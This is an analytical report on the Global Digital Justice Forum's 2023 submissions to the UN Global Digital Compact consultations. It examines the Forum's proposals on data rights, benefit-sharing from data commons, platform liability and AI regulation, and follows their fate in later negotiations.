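# The Global Digital Justice Forum's Submissions to the UN Global Digital Compact Consultations, 2023

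## Who was the Global Digital Justice Forum, and what was it responding to?

The Global Digital Justice Forum (the Forum) is a coalition of development organisations, trade unions, feminist groups and digital rights networks. In the first half of 2023 it took part in a United Nations consultation on the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a set of shared commitments on digital technology that governments adopted the following year. The Forum submitted a seventeen-page paper (the April submission), and staff of its secretariat, the Indian organisation IT for Change, spoke at UN sessions between February and June. Their main complaint was that a handful of companies from rich countries had taken control of the world's data and of the platforms people depend on. They argued that the Compact should give governments and communities in the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and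 Latin America) the means to take back some of that control.

### How the UN ran the consultation

The Compact began as a proposal by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. In September 2020, governments marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a political declaration, and a year later Guterres followed it with a report, *Our Common Agenda*. IT for Change's *Consultation on Global Digital Compact* (2023) recounts that the report proposed a "technology track" in which governments, UN bodies, companies, civil society, academics and individuals would agree on shared principles for an "open, free, and secure digital future for all". The Forum disputed the inclusion of companies on the same terms as governments.

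Two ambassadors led the intergovernmental side of the work. In October 2022 the president of the General Assembly, Csaba Kőrösi, appointed Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Claver Gatete of Rwanda as co-facilitators, the UN's name for diplomats who steer a process among member states. In a letter of 16 January 2023, Eneström and Gatete (2023) took seven key issues from *Our Common Agenda*:

- connecting everyone to the internet, including all schools
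- avoiding the fragmentation of the internet into separate networks
- protecting data
- applying human rights online
- accountability for discrimination and misleading content
- regulation of artificial intelligence
- digital commons, meaning shared digital resources, as a global public good

They added that the Sustainable Development Goals would be an important basis. Governments set these seventeen goals, on poverty, health, education and other issues, in a 2015 plan called the 2030 Agenda.

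The road map in the same letter reserved ten dates for "deep dives", sessions that would each cover one theme, which the ambassadors had yet to choose. They held eight, on six days between 27 March and 14 June, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. General consultations came first, with governments on 30 January, with civil society, young people and academics on 3 February, and with companies and the internet's technical community on 10 February.

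A deep dive left little room for argument. Eneström and Gatete (2023) explained the format in a letter of 18 April, ahead of the session on data protection. Briefers with technical expertise would introduce the topic, and the ambassadors asked them not to speak only from their own organisation's point of view. Member state delegates would then speak in person in New York for up to three minutes each, while outside groups registered to take part remotely. In their guiding questions on data protection, the ambassadors asked how to guard personal data against misuse, what principles would let everyone contribute to and benefit from "digital trade and economy", and how tools such as encryption could help innovation while keeping data safe. They did not ask who owns data, the question the Forum most wanted to discuss.

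Written contributions went instead to the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy), Amandeep Singh Gill. His role is easy to confuse with the ambassadors', because groups registered for the ambassadors' sessions through the Tech Envoy's website. Kőrösi distinguished the roles when he opened the 24 April session, thanking the two ambassadors for their commitment as co-facilitators and the Tech Envoy for supporting the process (*Meeting organized by Global Digital Compact co-facilitators*, 2023).

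The Tech Envoy's office invited "everyone, everywhere" to write in by 30 April 2023. According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network of more than 700 partners that also responded, the form had eight headings: the seven issues from *Our Common Agenda* and an open one for "other areas". Under each heading, respondents could set out core principles for everyone and commitments for governments, companies, civil society and others, then add further comments. The boxes for principles and commitments each held 2,500 characters. Organisations could also send a paper. The United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists more than 170, the earliest from May 2022, months before the ambassadors took up their post. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft each sent one, as did the United States, China, and the G77, the main bloc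 of developing countries at the UN.

The Forum's paper, *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, is on that list. The Forum kept to the Tech Envoy's seven headings and used the open one for "A Feminist Approach to the Digital Transition". Under each heading it stated the problem, then set out principles, goals and actions. The Tech Envoy's office had asked what every kind of participant, including companies, should commit to, but the Forum addressed its actions only to the multilateral system and governments. It proposed taxing, auditing and regulating companies, and nowhere invited them to make pledges as partners.

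### The coalition and its secretariat

Fifteen organisations signed the April submission as members of the Forum. IT for Change, the Just Net Coalition and the Latin American Information Agency (ALAI) work on technology and communication. Others came to digital policy from other fields. Public Services International is a global federation of public sector unions, Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era (DAWN) is a network of feminists from the Global South, and the ETC Group follows new technologies and corporate concentration in farming and food. Oxfam International is the best known of the fifteen. The rest are Campaign of Campaigns, Equidad, Global Policy Forum, the Belgian research group GRESEA, Social Watch, Third World Network, the Transnational Institute, and the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO) in the Netherlands.

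Six more organizations endorsed the text, or "validated" it in the Forum's word, after members shared it with their partners. Four are Latin American communication groups: ALER, an association for popular education and communication; FARCO, a network of Argentina's community radio stations; Internet Bolivia; and Internet Ciudadana, which also translated the submission into Spanish. The other two are the Global Initiative for Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and the news agency Pressenza.

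The Forum said the paper resulted from several months of consultation with "several communities in the Global South". It did not name the communities or describe how it had consulted them, so the claim is hard to assess. The coalition also has members in Brussels and Amsterdam, so it does not straightforwardly represent the South, though its unions, feminist networks and community broadcasters do reach people whom technology policymakers rarely consult.

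IT for Change coordinates the Forum. It describes itself as a not-for-profit organisation working on digital technologies and global justice. On *Global Digital Justice Forum*, its page collecting the coalition's outputs, it lists itself as secretariat. The UN's list of papers also includes a second one from April 2023, which IT for Change wrote with the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation.

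### What the Forum meant by "digital justice"

The Forum said that a "digital justice vision" guided its work. The closest it came to defining the phrase was a list of five aims in its April submission. The members want the governance of technology to be democratic and its systems less centralised. They regard the internet as a global commons that belongs to everyone. They favour technology that communities direct and that does not exhaust nature or deepen inequality between men and women, as part of an international order in which countries choose their own path of development. They call for an end to corporate impunity, and for laws on data, AI and platforms that rest on human rights and economic justice. Digital justice in this sense is mainly about who makes decisions and who benefits, and internet access is only a small part of it.

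The Forum's most important claim is that the "so-called digital divide is fundamentally a development divide". The digital divide usually means the gap between people with and without internet access, and the usual remedy is to build networks and make them cheaper. At the session on digital inclusion on 27 March, Viraj Desai of IT for Change argued that the poorest countries lack digital and social capabilities, such as publicly owned platforms and data systems, and that this lack "perpetuates the development divide" (IT for Change, 2023). Desai added that being drawn online on exploitative or manipulative terms does not count as meaningful inclusion. On this view, even if a country connected every village, most of the value could still flow abroad.

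The argument is plausible, but neither the March statement nor the April submission offers evidence that connection without ownership leaves poor countries no better off. Access also still comes first in practice, because nobody can benefit from a public data system they cannot reach. The Forum did not deny this. It called internet access a human right and asked governments to fund it as a public service. But it objected to stopping at access, and to making the 2030 Agenda "dependent on digitalization".

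The idea had been taking shape for about a decade. The Forum cited eight earlier works by its members and their allies, including the Just Net Coalition's 2014 Delhi Declaration, which called for a just and equitable internet, and its 2019 *Digital Justice Manifesto*. In March 2019 the coalition met in Bangkok with Focus on the Global South and the trade campaign Our World Is Not For Sale to work towards what the coalition's *Equity and social justice in a digital world* (2019) called a "digital justice agenda". One participant, Adriana Foronda of InternetBolivia.org, had prepared trade talks at the foreign ministry and was writing a thesis on an EU import measure and the resulting World Trade Organization dispute. Her organization endorsed the Forum's April 2023 submission. The trade connection helps explain why the Forum talks about data much as earlier campaigners talked about minerals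 or seeds, as a resource that leaves the South cheaply and comes back as an expensive product.

The Declaration of Feminist Digital Justice, a joint project of DAWN and IT for Change, added gender to this economic argument. The April submission also combines the two. It discusses women's unpaid care work alongside tax avoidance by technology companies, and calls for reform of international tax rules so that states can afford public care services.

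A still older reference point is the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Its texts remain the basis of UN internet policy. They promised an information society centred on people and oriented to development, and recognised a role for governments, companies and civil society. How equal those roles should be is still disputed. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Input to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), from a digital rights network outside the Forum, treated the Compact as a chance to "reinterpret" the WSIS vision. The Forum insisted more strongly that the WSIS outcomes were still valid. It held that governments had failed to carry them out, and it wanted the Compact to see them fully implemented.

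### Nine inputs, and whose they were

IT for Change's page lists nine inputs from the Forum to the Compact between February and June 2023. They cover seven of the eight deep dives. The page has no entry for the eighth, on digital trust and security, which was held on the afternoon of 25 May. Every speaker came from IT for Change.

| Date (2023) | Session or theme | Speaker | On whose behalf, in the text itself |
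|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | General consultation with civil society, youth and academia | Viraj Desai | IT for Change |
| 27 March | Digital inclusion and connectivity | Viraj Desai | IT for Change |
| 13 April | Internet governance | Amay Korjan | No text found |
| 24 April | Data protection | Viraj Desai | No text found |
| April | April submission, on eight themes | None (written) | The Forum |
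| 8 May | Human rights online | Viraj Desai | IT for Change |
| 25 May | AI and other emerging technologies | Merrin Muhammed Ashraf | No text found |
| 14 June | Global digital commons | Viraj Desai | IT for Change (summary only) |
| 14 June | Accelerating progress on the Sustainable Development Goals | Amay Korjan | No text found |

The last column conflicts with the page's headings. On 3 February, Desai told delegates "I represent IT for Change, India" and did not mention the Forum, according to the text preserved as IT for Change's *Input for Global Digital Compact* (2023). Desai also spoke only for IT for Change on 27 March and again on 8 May, when the comments were made "on behalf of my organization" (IT for Change, 2023). IT for Change's *Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2023) uses the same attribution in its summary of the first 14 June statement, and counts that session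 as Desai's fourth consultation. The other three are the sessions of 3 February, 27 March and 8 May, so the count omits 24 April, when Desai spoke on data protection according to the list of Forum inputs. Either the count is wrong or Desai attended on 24 April without speaking.

Speakers seem to have started representing the coalition later. In December 2023, Ashraf addressed the UN for IT for Change (2023) "as a member of" the Forum. By February 2024, the speaker for the Global Digital Justice Forum (2024) spoke on behalf of both the coalition and IT for Change. The most likely explanation for the 2023 entries is that the secretariat filed its own earlier statements under the coalition's name once the coalition had a public profile.

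Only the April submission, which fifteen organisations signed, can safely be taken to represent the whole coalition. Much of the other material agrees with it. The data rights that Desai listed on 8 May match those in the submission almost word for word, and the 14 June summary condenses its chapter on the digital commons. But in February Desai said that Big Tech must answer for "crimes against humanity and democracy", an accusation that does not appear in the submission. It would be wrong to attribute that claim to Oxfam or a trade union federation.

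### What the co-facilitators reported back

Eneström and Gatete had planned to spend the summer on an issues paper. On 1 September 2023 they sent every UN mission in New York a letter assessing the deep dives and the wider consultations. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2023) reproduces the letter in full. The Secretary-General had already published his own proposal for the Compact, a policy brief, in May.

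The ambassadors found wide support for a Compact based on the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 2030 Agenda. The rest of their account reflected little of the Forum's argument. They treated the digital divide mainly as a problem of connecting the 2.7 billion people still offline, through public-private partnerships and greater investment. On data, they wrote about people's control over their own information and about balancing protection with free flow across borders. They did not mention communities' claims to the data drawn from them, or the market power of large companies. On internet governance, they reported "strong support" for sustaining and strengthening the multistakeholder approach, in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments.

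That was the ambassadors' impression of the discussion, and their letter gives no numbers and names no speakers. "Multistakeholder" can also mean different things, and the Forum objected to giving companies equal standing with governments, which the letter does not explicitly endorse. But specific wording from outside groups could enter the ambassadors' summary. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data had called data a "cross-cutting enabler of an open, secure, and fair digital future" in its written response, and the same phrase appears in the letter as a view that "many" had put forward. No phrase distinctive to the Forum appears there.

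Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's as co-facilitator in October 2023, and governments negotiated the text through the spring and summer of 2024. They adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political agreement, not a treaty, so its commitments are not legally binding.

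## What did the Forum want done about data and human rights?

Much privacy law relies on consent. A company tells people what it will do with their data, and they agree or refuse. In the April submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum argued that this puts an unreasonable burden on individuals, who have to stay constantly alert. Companies exploit this with "dark patterns", designs that nudge users into giving up more data than they meant to.

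Anonymising the data does not solve the problem either. Suppose a lender trains a scoring system on anonymised repayment records, and the system gives low scores to people from a district where defaults are common. The lender then turns down a new applicant from that district. Nobody has re-identified anyone in the records, and the applicant's data was never in them, so refusing consent would not have helped. The Forum called this group profiling. Its own examples were credit scoring aimed at vulnerable people and the algorithmic sorting of welfare claimants, which can deprive people of benefits they are entitled to.

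The Forum cited no studies of these harms. Rafael Zanatta, director of the São Paulo organisation Data Privacy Brasil, made a similar argument at the UN session on data protection on 24 April. In *Data Privacy Brasil's contribution for the Thematic Deep Dive of Data Protection*, Zanatta (2023) accepted that people still need individual control over their data, but wanted collective rights alongside it and more attention to the consequences for social groups. In their questions for the session, Eneström and Gatete had treated anonymisation as a way to innovate safely.

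The Forum asked governments to align their privacy laws with the Council of Europe's Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty. The treaty covers information about identifiable people, so on its own it would not cover much of the anonymised group data that worried the Forum. Two other proposals address that concern better. Governments would have to show that any profiling of welfare claimants was necessary and proportionate, and they would apply the precautionary principle to new data and AI systems, acting on serious risks without waiting for proof of harm.

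The Forum cared at least as much about who profits from data, which privacy law does little to address. It wanted communities to have a right to "own, control, generate value, and benefit from their data resources". Anita Gurumurthy, who directs IT for Change, and Nandini Chami set out the economics more fully a year later in *Data governance for equitable development* (2024). They traced the South's losses to its lack of means to process data, and cited UN figures from 2021 that put the United States and China's share of the market value of the world's largest digital platforms at almost 90%.

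The Forum also noted that raw data earns little as an export and that there is no agreed method for valuing it. The low earnings weaken the case for demanding payment for data, because they suggest that much of the value comes from processing. They better support the case for helping poor countries process data themselves, which the Forum also wanted.

### The new rights

The Forum asked for a "new class of data rights" within the international human rights system. The April submission lists seven:

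- access to data
- an explanation of automated decisions
- the right to be forgotten, meaning to have personal data deleted
- the right to be represented in digital systems, or to stay out of them
- a say in decisions about new uses of data
- protection from discrimination through data, including the unfair denial of public benefits
- data rights for people whose work is managed by algorithms

On 8 May, Desai, speaking for IT for Change, made some of these points more boldly, calling for the right "not to be datafied", to be free from algorithmic hate, and to share equally in the benefits of what others learn from data.

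Some of what the Forum wanted was already law in places such as the European Union, where people had rights to see and delete the data that companies held on them. A right to stay out of data systems would go further, but it would not stop group profiling, since a lender can still judge someone by their neighbours' records. It could also weaken the shared data pools that the Forum favoured. If many people from one group leave a health database, the results become less reliable for everyone in that group. The Forum did not say whether individuals could withdraw their data if their community had decided to pool it.

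The Forum also wanted a binding global agreement on digital rights, with "no-go areas where the data market cannot operate", but it did not name any such areas. Nearly three years later, in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work*, Gurumurthy (2026) still treated whether some data should ever be for sale as an open question.

The Forum regarded encryption and freedom from commercial surveillance as part of the right to privacy. Citing a 2022 UN human rights report, it opposed laws that would require general client-side scanning, in which software on a person's phone inspects messages before they are encrypted. This scanning leaves the encryption intact but lets whoever controls the software look at the content first.

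The proposals for workers were the most developed. The Forum wanted the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, to update its 1996 code of practice on workers' personal data in dialogue with unions. Unions would gain access to all the algorithms used at work and help audit them. Employers would have to negotiate before introducing surveillance tools, and workers could appeal against automated decisions. The code is only guidance, so unions would still need national laws to enforce it. Even so, a workforce has a known membership and often a union to bargain for it, while most of the communities the Forum had in mind have neither.

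### A commons with an entry price

The Forum proposed that governments manage large data sets as a commons and require dominant platforms to share the data they had gathered. It argued that no single company should own these data sets because they record many people's interactions with one another and with their surroundings. The value of the data would go to the communities "from whose interactions or territories the data was originally extracted". Bodies separate from the privacy regulators would run the data pools, presumably so that the regulators had no stake in the income.

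At the global level, the Forum's model was the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Under the Protocol, a company that wants a plant or microbe from another country generally needs that country's permission and must agree how to share the benefits. On 14 June Desai, again for IT for Change, argued that "source communities" have a prior claim on pooled data too, and warned that multinational companies could capture the value of the food and health data that UN bodies were considering pooling. The April submission asked for a Nagoya-style mechanism only for "global data public goods" of this kind. The mechanism would not have covered the data that Google or Meta keep to themselves, which the Forum left to national laws on data sharing.

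The mechanism would have to settle, for example, what should happen if clinics in three countries pooled the anonymised records of ten million people with diabetes and a company used them to build a tool that predicts kidney failure.

Consent is required, and patients can give it for the use of their own records, but not on behalf of other diabetics whom the tool will later assess. Under the Nagoya model, permission would come mainly from the three governments.

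Someone also has to negotiate with the company, and the Forum did not say who. A health ministry has lawyers and legal authority, but it may be keen to attract the company's investment. A patients' association would be closer to the patients but might represent only a few of them. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data has since recommended data trusts and cooperatives, which would negotiate access and a share of the value on a community's behalf, though somebody would still have to decide who belonged to each one.

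If the company made $50 million a year from the tool and paid 1% of it into the pool, the pool would receive $500,000, or five cents per patient. That is too little to be worth paying to individuals, so the money would have to go to clinics or public health programmes. The company could also provide a benefit other than cash. Gurumurthy and Chami proposed that vaccines developed from shared microbial sequences should be available to everyone as a public good. Similarly, the company could give the three countries the kidney tool for free, which would probably be worth far more to patients than five cents each.

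Governments at the World Health Organization (WHO) have been negotiating a narrower version of this bargain, in which countries share pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for benefits such as vaccines. According to *PABS IGWG7 Debriefing of Informals* (2026), they spent six days in June and July 2026 on draft proposals, including contracts and rules for sequence databases. Patient records raise harder privacy questions than viruses, and work on them is less advanced. In Transform Health's *Reflections from the 158th WHO Executive Board meeting* (2026), campaigners were still asking governments for a resolution on health data governance.

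### What the Cali Fund shows about collecting the money

The comparison with plants has limits. A company needs at least one physical sample of a plant, and the country can refuse to let it leave. But anyone with access to a data set can copy it in seconds, and the people it came from may never find out. The case for restricting data is also weaker, because a second researcher does not use it up and might discover something valuable. Communities also overlap, so a city, an ethnic group, a nation and an international association of diabetics could all claim the same medical record.

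Biodiversity negotiators had already run into these problems. Companies no longer always need a sample, because they can work from genetic sequences in free public databases. Governments responded in 2024 with the Cali Fund, which does not try to trace each sequence. It asks drug, cosmetics, biotechnology and breeding companies that use such data for 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision for the October 2026 talks in Yerevan, would divide the money by formula, with half going to indigenous peoples and local communities. The other half would go to developing countries and economies in transition, mostly according to an index of their biodiversity. A similar fund for health or food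 data would avoid arguments over which community produced which record.

The difficulty is getting companies to pay. The fund's designers had mentioned a billion dollars a year. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) gives a balance of $997 at the end of the fund's first year, after one donation of $1,000, $7 in interest and a $10 fee. By 20 October 2026, three companies had paid a total of $7,085. Under the Yerevan draft, the fund would have to reach $150 million, more than 20,000 times that total, to pay out before governments settle the final formula.

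Contributions are voluntary. Juliette Landry of the Paris think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law to encourage payment, or was even discussing one. The drug industry's international federation objected to the design, arguing that it overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines.

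Landry cautioned against calling the fund a failure based on the sum collected so far, and it has been running for less than two years. Even so, its record supports the Forum's preference for binding rules. It also suggests that such rules would be hard to get, since governments agreed that companies should contribute but left contributions voluntary. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan. The draft on sequence data kept the payment rates "indicative" and proposed another working group.

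### Platforms and a public moderation system

The Forum's human rights demands also covered what people see online. The Forum criticised Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for most of what their users post. It argued that the law lets companies avoid responsibility for the hate and misinformation that their algorithms spread. It wanted to keep full protection only for services that simply carry content, such as internet providers. Social media companies would keep their protection only if they met human rights obligations when deciding what to promote and remove. News aggregators and online publishers would be liable as publishers.

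It is sensible to distinguish between storing a post and recommending it to a million people. But liability also gives companies a reason to delete anything doubtful, since wrongly deleting a post usually costs them less than a lawsuit. The Forum tried to offset this by proposing that users have the right to contest automated decisions, receive an explanation and seek redress.

The Forum's riskiest proposal was a public AI system for content moderation. Each country would set up an independent agency to build the system, using standards that the public could debate and inspect. Every digital media service operating there, public or private, would have to use it. This would make moderation rules more open, but one system would control what a whole country can post. Someone banned by one platform today can often move to another, whereas under the Forum's plan a mistake or a secret government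 instruction would apply everywhere. The Forum also wanted the agency to review the state's takedown orders, but did not explain who would check the agency. Where the government already controls the regulators, the plan would give it a ready-made tool for censorship.

ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, saw a similar danger in the UN's own agenda. In *UN: Global Digital Compact must prioritise human rights*, it called the theme of "discrimination and misleading content" too vague and warned that it could lead to crackdowns on dissent. The group also took a different view of new rights, arguing that the rights people have offline apply online and that existing human rights law is flexible enough for digital technology. It wanted the Compact to stay consistent with that law so that technology companies would not receive contradictory guidance.

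The Forum considered it "simplistic" to equate rights from before the digital age with those people need now. On 8 May Desai put this more carefully, saying that the basic norms endure but the legal instruments for applying them are out of date. On that reading the two sides are fairly close. Lawyers could use existing rights to equality and privacy to protect people from a discriminatory welfare algorithm, and ARTICLE 19 itself wanted appeals, redress and red lines for AI. The two sides differ more over money. It is much harder to find an existing right to a share of the profits from a community's data, so the Forum did need something new for that.

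The later negotiations partly support ARTICLE 19's caution. In an April 2025 policy brief for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, Aishwarya Narayanan described sharp disputes over human rights. Governments struggled to agree on wording about online violence against women and on whether to mention the right to development. If they had reopened the list of rights, they might have ended up with a weaker one.

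### Whose sovereignty?

The Forum based its economic claims on data sovereignty, but it used the term in two ways. In its chapter on data protection, sovereignty belongs to "peoples and communities", while in the chapter on the digital commons it belongs to nation states, which must be free to write their own data laws. The Forum tried to connect the two by describing the people's right as an extension of the state's right and duty to pursue development.

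When a government and its people disagree over data, the Forum's April submission does not settle whose sovereignty takes precedence. If a health ministry sold access to the medical records of an indigenous group that objected, the group could appeal to the sovereignty of peoples and the ministry to the sovereignty of the state. The Forum did want to restrict message scanning and welfare profiling by governments, which would protect people's privacy but would not give the group a veto over the sale.

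The ambiguity remained in 2026. Gurumurthy cited Iran and Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, as critics of a purely individual approach to data. Iran had argued that collective data belongs to a country's entire population and that others must respect the country's digital sovereignty. Derechos Digitales wanted indigenous communities to have collective protections and a right to prior consultation. A government could easily adopt Iran's position while ignoring its own indigenous communities. Data Privacy Brasil has offered a more practical definition: the capacity of states, communities and institutions to set and enforce safeguards over data in the public interest. It distinguishes this from requiring companies to store data within a country's borders. But this definition also doesn't establish whether states or communities take priority when they disagree.

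### What governments agreed, and what has happened since

The Compact created no new class of data rights. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* lists the data topics it covers: privacy and security, common standards, data for development, cross-border flows, and compatibility between national rules. Governments recognised the potential benefits of secure cross-border flows and agreed to keep consulting on how to make them easier, although the Forum had complained that unrestricted flows hold poor countries back.

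Paragraph 48 of the Compact came closest to the Forum's proposals. In it, governments asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to set up a working group on data governance, and said its recommendations may include "considerations of sharing the benefits of data". The group has 27 government members and 27 others, including eight each from business and civil society. Gurumurthy is a member, according to IT for Change, so the Forum's secretariat is represented in the group.

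Members first had to agree on what the group was for. In draft terms of reference from March 2025, the secretariat of the CSTD (2025) called for detailed proposals for "equitable benefit-sharing mechanisms", but at their first meeting, in May, members decided to start again. The United States argued that data governance is a national matter, consistent with state sovereignty, and that the group should only share information and build skills. The Forum had invoked sovereignty to free poor countries from global rules that favour large companies, but the United States was now using it to oppose any global principles, which would include the benefit sharing the Forum wanted.

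In July 2025 members approved terms that simply refer back to paragraph 48. The group works by consensus, and its chair records any unresolved disagreements. Brazil and a business representative, Nick Ashton-Hart, lead the discussions on sharing benefits. In a summary of 23 written contributions, prepared for the September meeting, "benefits" included social and environmental gains as well as money. The summary also listed a need for more research into who gains from data-driven innovation.

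In the submissions that Gurumurthy reviewed in January 2026, the members and observers remained far apart. Canada wanted strong privacy laws, along with trade agreements that prohibit restrictions on data flows. The International Chamber of Commerce saw no real conflict between free flows and national control. Gurumurthy wanted to keep data flows out of trade negotiations.

The group had planned to hold its sixth meeting in April 2026, but the meeting was eventually scheduled for June, to discuss a first draft of the progress report, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). UNCTAD then scheduled an eighth meeting for 4 and 5 November, also to prepare the report. Governments had asked for the report by the General Assembly's 81st session, which runs until September 2027, so the group still has time. Its recommendations will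 not be binding.

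## What did the Forum ask for on AI?

In its April 2023 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum complained that "an unhelpful long-termism" was guiding the study of AI risks. Long-termism is the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. In AI policy, critics often use the word for a preoccupation with what much more powerful systems might one day do, such as escape human control. The Forum thought this had led to much talk about "ethical AI" but little action on harms that had already begun, namely the concentration of economic and political power and systems that entrenched existing inequalities.

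The Forum did not name anyone who held this view, and the link it drew with "ethical AI" is puzzling because many AI ethics researchers worked on present problems such as biased hiring software, and some sharply criticized long-termism. The Forum may have meant that companies could endorse ethical principles without changing how they did business. It was also concerned about catastrophe, calling military misuse of AI a "real threat" and asking for a worldwide ban on letting machines control the launch of nuclear weapons.

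### What the rules would require

The Forum wanted a mandatory assessment of an AI system's risks to human rights before anyone used it, and another once it was running. The second assessment matters because software that picks out welfare claims likely to be fraudulent, for example, may seem fair in trials but start rejecting honest claims in real use. Under the Forum's proposals, the government of a poor country would keep a foreign company out of the market if the company would not follow the country's transparency rules.

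A country with no AI industry of its own can use access to its market to influence AI companies, even though it has no power over their headquarters. This works less well for small countries, because a company might give up sales to five million people rather than open its software to inspectors. The binding common standards the Forum called for would help, since a company could not so easily abandon fifty countries with the same rules. But the Forum did not say what the standards would contain or which UN body would write them.

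The Forum also wanted the precautionary principle to guide AI research and deployment "in all sectors", and cited the European Union as a precedent. The EU's draft AI law was narrower. It sorted systems into four levels of risk and kept its strictest rules for the most dangerous uses. Applying precaution everywhere would also have drawbacks that the Forum did not discuss. For example, a hospital with no radiologist may do better with a program that sometimes misreads scans than with nobody to read them.

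In its AI chapter, the Forum called for "breaking AI monopolies" but didn't explain how. Elsewhere in the submission, it proposed changing competition law so that large platforms would have to separate their marketplaces from their data services. Most of the biggest AI companies are American or Chinese, so only the US and Chinese governments could readily order a break-up. Poorer countries would depend more on another of the Forum's remedies, international public funding for AI models suited to local needs.

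The Forum asked governments to speed up binding rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The nuclear ban would probably be easier to agree on than to verify, because no nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its launch software.

### Why trade clauses could block an audit

The Forum asked governments to reject clauses, found in some trade agreements, that forbid them to demand source code (the instructions programmers write) from foreign companies. Companies want this protection because officials could leak the code to a local competitor. But the clauses can obstruct a regulator who wants to read the welfare software's code to check whether it marks people down for living in a certain district.

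Most of these clauses have exceptions, so the dispute is largely about how much the exceptions allow. In February 2026, India and the EU released the text of a trade agreement that broadly prohibits requiring access to source code. Kushe (2026) argued in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* that the agreement's exceptions are narrow and mostly reactive. A regulator might be able to demand the code after something has gone wrong, but not inspect every system before it goes on sale, as the Forum's advance assessments would require. The European digital rights network EDRi (2025) similarly warned that the EU's digital trade agreements could severely limit its own ability to audit AI, despite exceptions for public authorities.

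The problem is real but easy to overstate, because an AI model's behavior depends heavily on its training data and reading the code may reveal little. A regulator could learn more by submitting a thousand invented welfare claims that differ only in the claimant's address, which would show whether the program discriminates, though not always why. The exceptions are also changing as regulators respond to AI, according to *Source Code Provisions and Evolving Exceptions in Economic Agreements*, a 2025 article in a trade law journal. A well-drafted exception for routine audits might satisfy the Forum without removing the clause.

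Developments at the World Trade Organization have favored the Forum's position. D. Ravi Kanth reported in March 2026, in an article carried by Forum member Third World Network, that the Biden administration had removed the provisions on source code and cross-border data flows from a draft e-commerce agreement. That month, 66 members decided to put the agreement into effect among themselves, without the United States. The topics listed in the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) include consumer protection, electronic payments and data protection, but not source code.

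Governments also negotiate bilateral deals, such as the India–EU agreement and several that the United States has announced during Donald Trump's second term. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), a guide to the US deals from the technology industry group CCIA, has a heading on source code disclosure. A government could therefore avoid the clause at the WTO but still accept it in a deal with a much larger partner, which is harder to refuse.

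### The Māori licence

The Forum wanted the social value of AI to go to the communities whose data made it possible. Its example was a Māori licence, the Whare Kōrero Kaitiakitanga License, for language data that a community has built together. *Kaitiakitanga* roughly means guardianship. As the Forum described it, the licence requires anyone who makes a product from the data to return that product to the common pool and let the community use it.

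For example, a company could train a transcription program on recordings that two thousand people made of themselves reading Māori sentences, but local schools and radio stations would have to be able to use the program. The program would also join the recordings in the pool. If another developer improved how it handled a particular dialect, that developer would have to return the improved version, and nobody would have to calculate what each recording was worth.

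This arrangement lets the people who collect the data set the terms themselves, whereas governments would probably do most of the negotiating under the Nagoya-style arrangement that the Forum proposed for health and food data. It resembles a Creative Commons "share-alike" licence, which requires anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. The Forum wanted intellectual property reforms to introduce similar licences for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

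This arrangement works better for recordings of a small language than for data from the whole internet. Good recordings of a language with few speakers are scarce, so a company has a reason to accept the conditions. A general chatbot learns from an enormous range of material, and its developer is unlikely to hand over the entire model in return for one community's recordings. The conditions are also hard to enforce. A company that copies the recordings from a public website may claim that copyright law allows it to train on them without a licence, and the community would have to discover the copying and go to court.

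### Who was being long-termist?

If long-termism had shaped the UN consultation, it would most likely appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023), because the institute is known for its concern about extreme risks from advanced AI. For the paper, 41 people from 25 organisations proposed 224 ideas and then voted on them. The organisations included DeepMind, the OECD, the Ada Lovelace Institute and three groups with "long-term" in their names. More than half of those who answered a question about the Compact had not known the UN was preparing one.

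The participants wrote about discrimination, transparency and people's right to challenge automated decisions, and warned against concentrating power "in the hands of elites". The paper does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Like the Forum, the participants were wary of new UN principles that companies could use to "ethics-wash" their work. Because the institute was summarising the views of a mixed group, the paper shows what those people could support together and may not reflect the institute's own priorities.

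| Issue | The Forum | Future of Life Institute consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory assessments before and after deployment | Laws requiring independent testing, stricter where errors could do more harm |
| Nuclear launches | A global ban on non-human control | Consideration of a ban |
| Concentrated power | Break up monopolies | Named as a risk, with no plan to break up companies |
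| Sharing the gains | Return value to the communities that supplied the data | UN to assess schemes in which companies choose to share profits |
| Safety research | No proposal | More funding, and safeguards during research and development |
| New UN expert body | No proposal | A panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |

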